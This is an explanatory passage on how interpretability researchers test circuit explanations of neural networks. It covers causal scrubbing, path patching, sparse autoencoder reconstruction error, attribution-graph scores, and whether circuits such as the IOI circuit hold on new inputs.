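Redwood's researchers applied the method to the two induction heads in a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. They used text ending in tokens after which induction often helps. The model's loss was 0.160 and rose to 0.213 when the induction heads' outputs came from unrelated text. They used this 0.053 increase as their scale instead of the shuffled loss.

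In the textbook account, an induction head's query and value come directly from the tokens, and its key comes from a previous-token head. The researchers tested these claims separately and together, then refined them.

| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the typical effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
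| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Describes three of those heads more precisely | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first refinement helped because first-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation predictably. The next let the induction heads match a longer phrase instead of a single token. The researchers then exempted four heads from all swaps: the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token. This gave the highest score but left what those four heads do unexplained. In the final version, the three heads behaved as if they attended only to the current token, and the researchers no longer exempted the previous-token head. The score fell by five points, but the explanation became more specific.

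These hypotheses specified which information reaches the induction heads and by what route. Unlike the hypotheses in the researchers' other case study, they did not reduce what the heads compute to simple steps like those in the dice example.

### A parenthesis checker that scored worse than a constant guess

The second network was a three-layer transformer that classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has the same number of opening and closing parentheses and the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones as you read from left to right. The network was almost perfect on the test strings, with a loss of 0.0003.

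The broad explanation, in which two heads compare the counts and a third checks the nesting depth, recovered 88% of the loss. Earlier analysis had suggested that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and adding that check raised the score to 93%. The researchers pointed out that the 88% alone would not have revealed the missing check. Most strings that pass one version of the count test also pass the other, so the swaps rarely expose the difference.

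Redwood Research then specified how the heads obtain their information. It reports 88% with the details of the count test, 84% with the details of the depth test, and 72% with both, which corresponds to a loss of 1.22. A model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced", the actual share in the data, would have a loss of only 0.573.

On the study's scale, that constant guess would recover 87%. This figure is so high because the shuffled loss is 4.30, since the network is extremely confident and confident errors add a lot to the loss. But the comparison with a constant guess somewhat understates how good the explanation is. The scrubbed network classified 82% of strings correctly, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would be right for 74%. The explanation therefore preserved some information about the strings, but the swaps also produced many confident mistakes. Neither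 the 72% recovered nor the loss of 1.22 is enough to show this by itself.

### The IOI circuit and path patching

Alexandre Variengien, who helped discover the IOI circuit, later tested it with causal scrubbing at Redwood. He left the MLP blocks running on every path, as in the original study, but let attention heads pass on information only along the circuit's published connections. All other paths received a sentence from the same template with random names. The circuit kept 50% of the model's logit difference, compared with the published faithfulness of 87%. In a stricter test that also limited how the heads could communicate through MLP blocks, it kept 22%. The standard deviations across sentences were large, at 57 and 64 percentage points.

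Variengien attributed the drop to resampling, which does more damage here than mean ablation, and to testing paths instead of whole heads. The second reason is less certain because Miller and colleagues later found that cutting the unlisted connections under mean ablation raised the score. Variengien still considered the circuit one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but concluded that many other paths matter too.

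In his experiments, he specified which paths matter but not what the information on them means. This is path patching used to test a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues had used path patching to measure one head's effect on another. In *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended it to any set of paths from input to output. The important paths carry the original input and the rest carry a single alternative input, so each run needs only two inputs, whereas one hypothesis about parentheses required up to 51.

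They score a hypothesis by its average unexplained effect, which is the average difference between the model's output and the output after patching:

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect ÷ average effect of patching every path).

In the usual form of causal scrubbing, gains on some inputs can offset losses on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prevent this by taking the size of the difference on each input before averaging.

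They applied this to induction heads in a model of the same design, but on ordinary text. Here 0% meant doing no better than a hypothesis that the induction heads don't matter. The textbook account explained 28.2%, and successive additions raised this to 48.6%, 55.2% and 73.5%. The last improvement came from looking at individual tokens where the patched model did badly. These included words that had appeared earlier, such as "Newport", even where induction was not the reason to expect them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that one of the heads also "parrots", a function the textbook account leaves out. It makes earlier words more likely to recur, whether or not the text before them matches.

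A perfect score would not have shown that the explanation was complete. Suppose nine identical components vote and the majority determines the output. A hypothesis that lists any five of them has no unexplained effect, even though it omits the other four. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore say that their metric measures sufficiency, not completeness. Causal scrubbing has the same limitation, because the five listed components still determine the output. The incompleteness score could reveal the other four.

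### Wrong explanations that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes tests on small programs with known structure. In one test, a program added four digits in a fixed order, and the experimenters scrubbed it using each of the 24 possible orderings as the hypothesis. The correct ordering had a loss of 0, and orderings that got more of the intermediate sums wrong generally had a higher loss. Causal scrubbing worked as intended in this test, but it failed on programs that made errors.

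One such program added up a list of numbers and then wrongly added 2, so its error was always 2. The last number in each list was either +1 or −1. According to a false explanation, the program ignored this number, so the experimenters could swap it. In a quarter of cases, −1 replaced +1 and the error fell to 0. In another quarter, +1 replaced −1 and the error rose to 4. In the rest, neither the number nor the error changed. The average error was still 2, so the false explanation recovered 100% of the loss. Checking each input separately would have shown that the explanation was false, because the error changed in half the cases.

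*Practical Pitfalls* also presents a program that does no better than chance as an example of 100% recovery. In that example, the shuffled loss equals the program's own loss, so the formula divides by zero. The offset example is better evidence because its shuffled loss was 6.

Cancellation can also happen within a single input. Suppose a model's main route adds 4 to the logit difference, an inhibiting part subtracts 1, and another route adds 1. If the explanation lists only the main route, scrubbing removes the other two effects but the total is still 4. Redwood Research gives the negative name movers as an example of inhibiting parts.

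A more specific explanation sometimes scores better for the wrong reason. One version of the depth test in the parenthesis checker recovered 77%, and the score rose to 84% when the researchers claimed that only some parts of each activation mattered. It rose because drawing the parts from separate strings diluted a signal that was pushing the network towards "unbalanced", so the researchers did not accept the higher score as an improvement.

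Swaps can't detect some other errors, however carefully the experimenter averages. If two features always occur together in the data, they sort the inputs into the same groups, so swaps can't show which of them a component detects. An explanation with a single step called "sort the list" also passes whether the network uses quicksort, mergesort or any other method that gives the same result. Someone who takes that step to mean a particular algorithm may be wrong, and the score won't show it. Splitting the step into smaller ones would let the experimenter tell the algorithms apart.

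*Practical Pitfalls* recommends more specific hypotheses, scores for individual inputs, and caution with models that perform poorly on the task. Redwood's researchers proposed an adversary who can add detail to an explanation wherever this changes the score most. In the example with three routes, the adversary could add the inhibiting part, lowering the scrubbed model's score from 4 to 3 and showing that the explanation had left something out. In the parenthesis study, the adversary could require all parts of an activation to come from the same string, returning the score to 77%.

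### What became of the method

Redwood stopped its interpretability work a few months after these studies. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that the results had helped convince the team to stop, and that he doubted anyone could explain a non-toy model very faithfully. He thought others had not adopted causal scrubbing partly because it is awkward to implement and makes their explanations look bad. In another retrospective comment, a project member admitted being confused about what scores such as 20% or 50% mean, and proposed judging explanations by their uses, such as finding inputs that make a model fail.

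A low score shows that some swap permitted by the explanation affects the model, so the explanation is wrong or incomplete somewhere. The case for abandoning faithful explanations depends on how much that error matters for a given purpose, which the score doesn't measure.

Recent work uses causal scrubbing more as a standard than as a routine test. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models with most weights set to zero, which made their circuits unusually simple. One circuit for closing a quoted string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The circuits still did not fully meet the standard. Activations that supposedly had the same meaning were interchangeable on only some tasks, and replacing unimportant activations with random ones from the training data did much more damage than replacing them with their means.

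Gao and colleagues therefore used mean ablation. They argued that unnatural values should usually hurt a circuit, so a good score is unlikely to be an accident. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a possible exception, in which a model switches to a backup when a component is inactive. If the component's average output resembles its inactive output, mean ablation activates the backup and makes the component look unimportant. Gao and colleagues guarded against some of these errors by also removing the circuit itself, which badly damaged performance.

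They rejected patching between matched prompts because it misses whatever the prompts share. In a task about the type of a Python variable, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so patching would have left out the part of the circuit that copies this name to the end of the prompt.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) applies the principle behind causal scrubbing to transformers trained on sequences from a random process. The experimenters specified the process, so they know which hidden states an explanation should recover. Barez and colleagues list causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check a proposed mechanism. The other, interchange intervention, swaps an activation that should matter and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

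## Measuring what the explanation leaves unexplained

The tests so far start from a behaviour and ask whether a circuit preserves it. Researchers can also start from the network's activity and ask how much of it an explanation reproduces. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² ÷ average of ‖*y* − *ȳ*‖²)

Here *y* is the measured activity, *ŷ* is the explanation's prediction, *ȳ* is the average activity, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. The part in brackets is the fraction of variance unexplained. Suppose a neuron's activity on four inputs is 2, 4, 6 and 8, and an explanation predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 20, so 10% of the variance is unexplained. Predicting the average every time would explain none of the variance. A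 worse prediction scores below zero, as the first simulation of the worm's wiring did.

Some papers, such as *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026), instead divide by the average of ‖*y*‖², without subtracting the mean. In the example, this would reduce the unexplained share from 10% to 1.7%. Percentages from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same divisor.

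### An estimate for the visual cortex

Neuroscientists used this measure long before interpretability researchers did. The primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, is one of the most studied areas of the brain. In the standard model, a V1 neuron filters the image through its receptive field, a pattern of light and dark that it responds to. The activity of neighbouring neurons then scales the result, which passes through a simple nonlinear function.

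In 2004 and 2005, Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued that this model accounted for only a small part of what V1 does. They put the question in the title of a book chapter, *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* The calculation, as presented by Olshausen in *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, multiplies two rough numbers:

share understood = share of cells studied × share of their variance explained ≈ 0.4 × (0.3 to 0.4) = 0.12 to 0.16

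The first number corrects for biased sampling, since electrodes most easily pick up neurons that are large or fire often. The second comes from comparing the model's predictions with recordings. For one cell responding to natural images that changed over time, the correlation was 0.362, so the model explained about 13% of the variance.

The calculation accounts for both missing components and missing variation, but it counts the unstudied cells as completely unexplained. If the standard model worked as well for them as for the others, the share understood would be 30–40%. Nobody could tell which figure was closer to the truth without recording from those cells.

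Part of the gap was due to the model. In 2019, *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* compared networks that predict the activity of V1 neurons in macaques. Networks whose first stage detected varied, complex shapes did much better than those that started with classical striped filters. The improvement was larger for neurons already known to prefer complex patterns.

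### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of V1 would not explain all the variance, because a neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same image. The largest share that any model of the stimulus could explain is the noise ceiling:

noise ceiling = variance due to the stimulus ÷ (variance due to the stimulus + variance between repeats)

If half of a neuron's variance remains when the image stays the same, a model that predicts its responses from the image can explain at most 50% of the variance. A model that explains 35% has explained 70% of what it could. For the worm model fitted to the signalling atlas, its developers similarly compared the accuracy of its predictions with how well the measurements matched across animals.

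An artificial network normally has no such ceiling. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the same input produces the same activations every time, so a perfect explanation would explain 100% of the variance. If an explanation leaves 27% of a network's activity unexplained, researchers cannot dismiss any of that 27% as noise, because the network computed all of it from its input. Some of it may still have no effect on the output.

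### Sparse autoencoders and what they miss

Attention heads and MLP blocks are large units that do many things, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network to find better units. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder, which Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, define as follows for an activation *x*:

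features = σ(*W*₁(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

reconstruction = *W*₂ × features + *b*

error = *x* − reconstruction

There are far more features than numbers in *x*, but σ sets most of them to zero for any given *x*, for example by keeping only the *k* largest. Training adjusts *W*₁, *W*₂, *b* and *c* to reduce the squared length of the error while keeping the features sparse. Ideally, each feature then represents one concept that a person can recognise.

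A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not how the model computed it. A transcoder uses the same design to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so it can replace the block. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Their best version used 360 active features per token and left an average of 27% of the variance unexplained, but the share varied widely between layers. When they allowed ten features in every layer, the unexplained share was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last.

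Adding features reduces the unexplained share, but slowly. Doubling the number of available features lowered it by about 11% of its value, and doubling the number active at once lowered it by about 9%. If the first trend continued, halving the unexplained share would take about 76 times as many available features. However, Zhuo and colleagues tested only a fourfold range, and earlier work on sparse autoencoders suggests that the error may level off above zero.

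That earlier result prompted Engels and colleagues to study the remainder, which they call dark matter. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of three models: two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They then used linear regression to predict an autoencoder's error from the original activation, fitting it on 150,000 activations and testing it on the rest.

The error is computed from the activation, so some relation between them was inevitable, but a linear map from the activation predicted a surprising amount of the error. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the autoencoder, and 70–95% of the variance in its squared length. Larger autoencoders also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Both results show that the errors have a pattern.

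The regression takes the full activation as input, including whatever the autoencoder missed, so it can predict the error without explaining what the missing part represents. Its main use is to divide the error into a linear part, which it predicts, and a nonlinear part, which it doesn't. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as autoencoders grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. For example, if an autoencoder leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, half of it nonlinear, a larger one might leave 22%, of which 15 percentage points would still be nonlinear.

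Engels and colleagues suspect that most of the nonlinear part does not consist of ordinary features that a larger autoencoder would eventually learn. To check, they trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences fit their hypothesis but are small. A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

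*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the same analysis to autoencoders trained only on clinical text. These autoencoders left a smaller error than general-purpose ones for the same model, Gemma 2 9B, but more of that error was nonlinear. This fits the idea that the linear part of the error contains features a general-purpose autoencoder had no room for. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), warns that researchers have used "dark matter" for several different quantities. It lists rare features and imperfect training among the possible sources of error. Curved arrangements of concepts could also require more features to approximate closely, but the review notes that curvature alone does not prove that some error must always remain.

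The size of the remainder also depends on what the researcher wants to reconstruct. Der and colleagues trained an autoencoder on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. Its normalised error on those averages was 0.097, so it seemed to capture about 90% of their content. On single tokens its error was 1.799, which is worse than predicting zero every time. Averaging had removed the detail that distinguishes one token from another, so the error on the averages could not include that loss.

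### Attribution graphs

A circuit explanation describes how features affect each other. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic do this with attribution graphs, each describing how a model produced one token on one prompt. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

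One of Lindsey and colleagues' prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

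To build such graphs, Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder and replace all the model's MLP blocks with it. They call the result the replacement model. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

With an error of 11.5%, the replacement model for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues left out those on which the original was more than 80% confident. Errors also build up, because each layer receives the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

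For this reason, the graphs describe a *local* replacement model, which differs from the first in two ways. It freezes the attention patterns and the divisors used for rescaling at the values they had in the original run. It also adds an error term to each MLP output at each token position:

MLP output = transcoder's reconstruction + error, where error = true output − reconstruction

The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, but it would do so however bad the transcoder was. If the transcoder had no features, it would reconstruct nothing, the error term would equal the whole MLP output, and the match would still be perfect. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the error terms are specific to the input, so the match doesn't carry over to other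 prompts either.

Each error term appears in the graph as an error node. Error nodes affect later nodes but have no inputs, so a researcher who traces the answer back to one can't trace it any further. However, error nodes keep the missing part of the explanation visible and measurable.

### Scoring a graph

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes with two scores. Zhuo and colleagues set out the steps. Let *A*(*v*, *u*) be the share of node *v*'s input that comes directly from node *u*, ignoring whether the effect is positive or negative. The shares for each node that has inputs add up to 1. Adding up the paths of every length gives the total influence of one node on another:

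*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. If *t* is the model's answer, then

replacement score = sum, over all prompt tokens *e*, of *B*(*t*, *e*).

Every path traced back from the answer ends at either a prompt token or an error node. The replacement score is the share that reaches the prompt. The completeness score looks at one step at a time:

completeness score = sum of *w*(*v*) × *s*(*v*) ÷ sum of *w*(*v*),

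where *s*(*v*) is the share of node *v*'s input that doesn't come from error nodes, and *w*(*v*) is the node's influence on the answer.

The two scores can differ widely. Suppose an answer depends on a chain of three steps, each of which gets 80% of its input from the step before and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8³ = 0.51. With ten such steps, completeness is still 0.80, but replacement drops to 0.11. Completeness here measures only how much of a graph's influence comes from features, which is much narrower than Wang and colleagues' use of the word to mean that a circuit contains everything the model uses.

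For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was similar, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. Cross-layer features shorten the paths, so error can enter at fewer points. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

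Shorter paths are easier to read but may not match the ones the model uses. On a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in, the graph from separate transcoders had a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforced each other, but the cross-layer graph did not show this chain. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. A graph could therefore score higher while being less faithful to the model's mechanism.

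Zhuo and colleagues averaged both scores over 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B. The table compares three ways of choosing which features are active.

| How the transcoder chooses active features | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned threshold for each feature | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Ten in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
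| The 360 strongest across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The first transcoder left the most variance unexplained but had a higher replacement score than the second. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher score to the first transcoder's larger number of active features, which gives influence more routes through the graph that avoid error nodes. Even with the best transcoder, almost 40% of the influence on the answer started from error nodes.

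Both scores also ignore the sign of each effect. If one error node raises the answer's logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2, both count as large influences, even though removing both would leave the logit unchanged. The scores measure how much of the graph's influence goes through features, not how well the features predict the output.

### What the graphs leave out

These scores apply to graphs with far too many nodes to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. Counting the removed nodes as error shows how much pruning lowers the score. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. The published diagrams are simpler still, because researchers group similar features by hand and show only the connections they find most interesting. Ameisen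 and colleagues don't score these diagrams because the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

Some omissions do not lower the scores at all, and even a graph with no error nodes could have them. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Haiku links the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer "Sally". It omits the induction step, in which attention finds "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B, but not how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

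The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when a prompt contains a familiar name. To explain why Haiku answers a question about a famous person, a researcher needs to know what turned the "can't answer" features off. Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with ones about an invented "Michael Batkin". They do not yet have a general way to search millions of inactive features for the few that matter.

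A feature node also counts as explained even if researchers have misunderstood it. In a study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct this mistake because they could test every pair of two-digit numbers. No such complete test exists for a feature that seems to represent harmful requests.

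Error nodes sometimes dominate parts of a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Haiku refused, but the graph could not show why. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

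### Variance is a poor guide to behaviour

Even a small share of unexplained variance can contain everything that matters for a behaviour. Suppose an activation varies independently in 100 directions, each with 1% of the variance. The model answers "yes" if the activation is positive in the first direction and "no" if it is negative, and the two answers are equally likely. An explanation that reproduces the other 99 directions perfectly, and predicts the average for the first, explains 99% of the variance but predicts the answer no better than chance. An explanation that reproduces only the first direction predicts the answer correctly every time, though it explains just 1% of the variance.

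A better test is to put the explanation's version of the activity back into the model and measure how the output changes. In the example, inserting the 99% reconstruction would destroy the behaviour, so the test would expose the problem. For sparse autoencoders, researchers commonly report the loss recovered. They calculate it as in causal scrubbing, but replace the scrubbed loss with the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and the shuffled loss with the loss after ablating the activation.

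The percentage of loss recovered can overstate how good the autoencoder's reconstruction is. For example, if the loss is normally 2, rises to 12 when the whole activation is ablated, and is 2.3 with the reconstruction, then the loss recovered is 97%. Ablating the whole activation does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison, so the rise of 0.3 over the normal loss is more informative.

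Engels and colleagues used this approach in Gemma 2 9B to test whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error affect the output. Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to the variance that part explained. On ordinary text, variance was therefore a fairly good guide to average loss, and the nonlinear part did affect the output. But an average over ordinary text barely reflects a behaviour that occurs on one token in ten thousand. To test an explanation of such a behaviour, researchers need to insert the reconstruction on prompts where the behaviour occurs and use a score specific to it, such as the logit difference.

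The damage also needs to be compared with a fair baseline. Engels and colleagues recount that Wes Gurnee found autoencoder errors increased the loss more than random changes of the same size, and called the errors pathological. In two later studies, the difference disappeared when the baseline was changes in the direction from one real activation to another. Apparently, the random changes were unusually mild, rather than the errors unusually harmful, probably because most random directions have little effect on the model.

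A reconstruction can preserve a model's output while using a different mechanism. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues changed the activity at one layer in both the 18-layer model and its local replacement, and compared how later layers responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The error terms made the two models match exactly before the change, but they stay constant, so they cannot correct the replacement afterwards.

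## Whether the explanation holds on new inputs

Researchers usually test a circuit on prompts much like the ones they used to find it. A circuit that passes could still be wrong about other prompts in several ways, each of which needs a different test. It might match the model on most examples of a task but fail on a few unusual ones, or fail when someone alters the prompts to make the task harder. The model might also handle different examples in different ways, so that no single circuit describes the task.

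### The worst examples of a task

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested the published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring to find out where each fails on its own task. For each task, they ran the circuit with resample ablation on all one million pairings of 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's (0 means the two are identical) and studied the highest values instead of the average.

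In this main test, a corrupted IOI sentence could differ from the uncorrupted one in its place and object as well as its names. The published explanation doesn't mention places or objects, so changing them should be harmless. In a less strict test, the two sentences differed only in their names, as in the original dataset, and the other tasks had similar restrictions.

| Circuit | Mean, any pair | Highest, any pair | Mean, matched pairs | Highest, matched pairs |
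|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |

Matching the pairs removed most of the average divergence for IOI, so most of it had come from changing the place and object. Some of that divergence may not matter for the task, because KL divergence covers every possible next word, while the circuit is meant to explain a choice between two names.

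But in all ten of the worst matched pairs, the circuit failed at the task itself, choosing the wrong name where the model chose the right one. For example, one clean sentence described Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and ended "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's top prediction was "Stephen", and the circuit's was "Jacob". In three of the pairs, the corrupted sentence also contained the wrong name, so the replaced signals might have inserted it, but that can't explain the other seven.

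Many of the worst IOI sentences mention a kiss or a necklace. The two researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit are active only in romantic contexts. The evidence is thin, because four of the ten worst unrestricted pairs involve a basketball and the dataset has only eight objects.

The Docstring circuit's failures have a clearer pattern. Seven of its ten worst unrestricted pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicted "file", which was not in the clean prompt. Components outside the circuit must therefore carry information about parameter names that affects the answer. The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Its worst cases had late years such as 1694, which leave few valid answers, but its top prediction still matched the model's.

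Extreme scores on single prompts can also be misleading. Miller and colleagues' percentages were misleading when the model's logit difference was close to zero, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found the same problem in circuits for subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are"). On one prompt, the faithfulness of a 31-edge circuit was 0.27 away from a perfect 1, while a larger circuit's was about 80 away. The worst scores again tended to occur where the model's effect was small. Without dividing by that effect, the gap between circuit and model was usually smaller on those prompts. The pattern persisted even when each prompt had its own circuit, so averaging over prompts was not the cause.

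This objection doesn't apply to the matched IOI failures, because KL divergence involves no such division and the circuit chose the wrong name.

### Sentences that should break the IOI circuit

The published rule for the IOI circuit is to discard the repeated name, so it gives no answer when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested such sentences only on the full model, which usually still got them right. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ran the circuit on them in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

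One variant of the prompt adds a clause such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that both names occur twice. Another variant mentions Mary a third time. The average logit difference was measured on 200 sentences of each kind.

| Sentences | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
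| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The published circuit solved sentences that it shouldn't be able to solve according to its own explanation, and did so better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers run the circuit alone. The heads that detect repeated names keep their input from the second "John", because the original study found that this input mattered. The test replaces their input from every other position, including the second "Mary". The circuit therefore receives a signal that "John" is a repeat but no such signal for "Mary", and it suppresses "John" every time. In the full model, some of these heads respond about equally to both repeated names.

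Comparing the circuit with the full model shows that the circuit reaches the right answers in a different way. Checking only the circuit's accuracy would have missed this difference and suggested that the circuit generalizes almost perfectly.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits that fit the new sentences. The circuits they found used only the original 26 heads and kept the original 110 connections, but added ten connections from the second "Mary" and ten more from the third. These circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference. No new name mover stood out, and the heads from the original circuit still had the largest effects.

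Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. This is fair for the list of heads, but the published connections were incomplete for the new sentences, and the three-step rule does not describe how the model handles them. It is also unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. One previous-token head often attends to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer. They leave the rest of the explanation to future work.

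### Simplified versions that match only on familiar inputs

New inputs can also show that a description of what a component computes is wrong. Researchers often study a component by simplifying its activity, for example by keeping only the directions in which it varies most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models simplified in this way still match the originals on unfamiliar inputs.

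Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The second attention layer does this by comparing queries with keys, so they simplified the model by reducing both to their main directions. With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often made different predictions. The main directions captured coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but missed finer detail that the model needed for unfamiliar strings.

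Another simplification had the opposite problem. It did slightly better than the original on strings with deeper nesting, which the original got right about 75% of the time. This version gave all the attention to the bracket with the highest score, and it matched the original on every other test. Someone relying on the simplified version would have overestimated how well the model handles deep nesting.

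Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in a four-layer model trained to complete Java code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the model's predictions matched the original's less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words repeated from earlier in a function. When they simplified one head, apparently an induction head, the predictions matched on 75% of these words in Java but on as few as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

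These experiments used small models and simplified one component at a time, but they show that a direction that varies little on familiar inputs can be important on others. Friedman and colleagues point to a similar problem in studies of the retina, where researchers long used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so those stimuli could not have revealed what these neurons do.

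The choice of dataset can also change what a single neuron seems to represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. This is a common way to guess a neuron's meaning. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to those that began with a date and described historical events. In novels, it responded most to sentences about a character taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

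Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences came from a neuron or from a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random sets. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions in the model's activity produced patterns just as often as neurons did.

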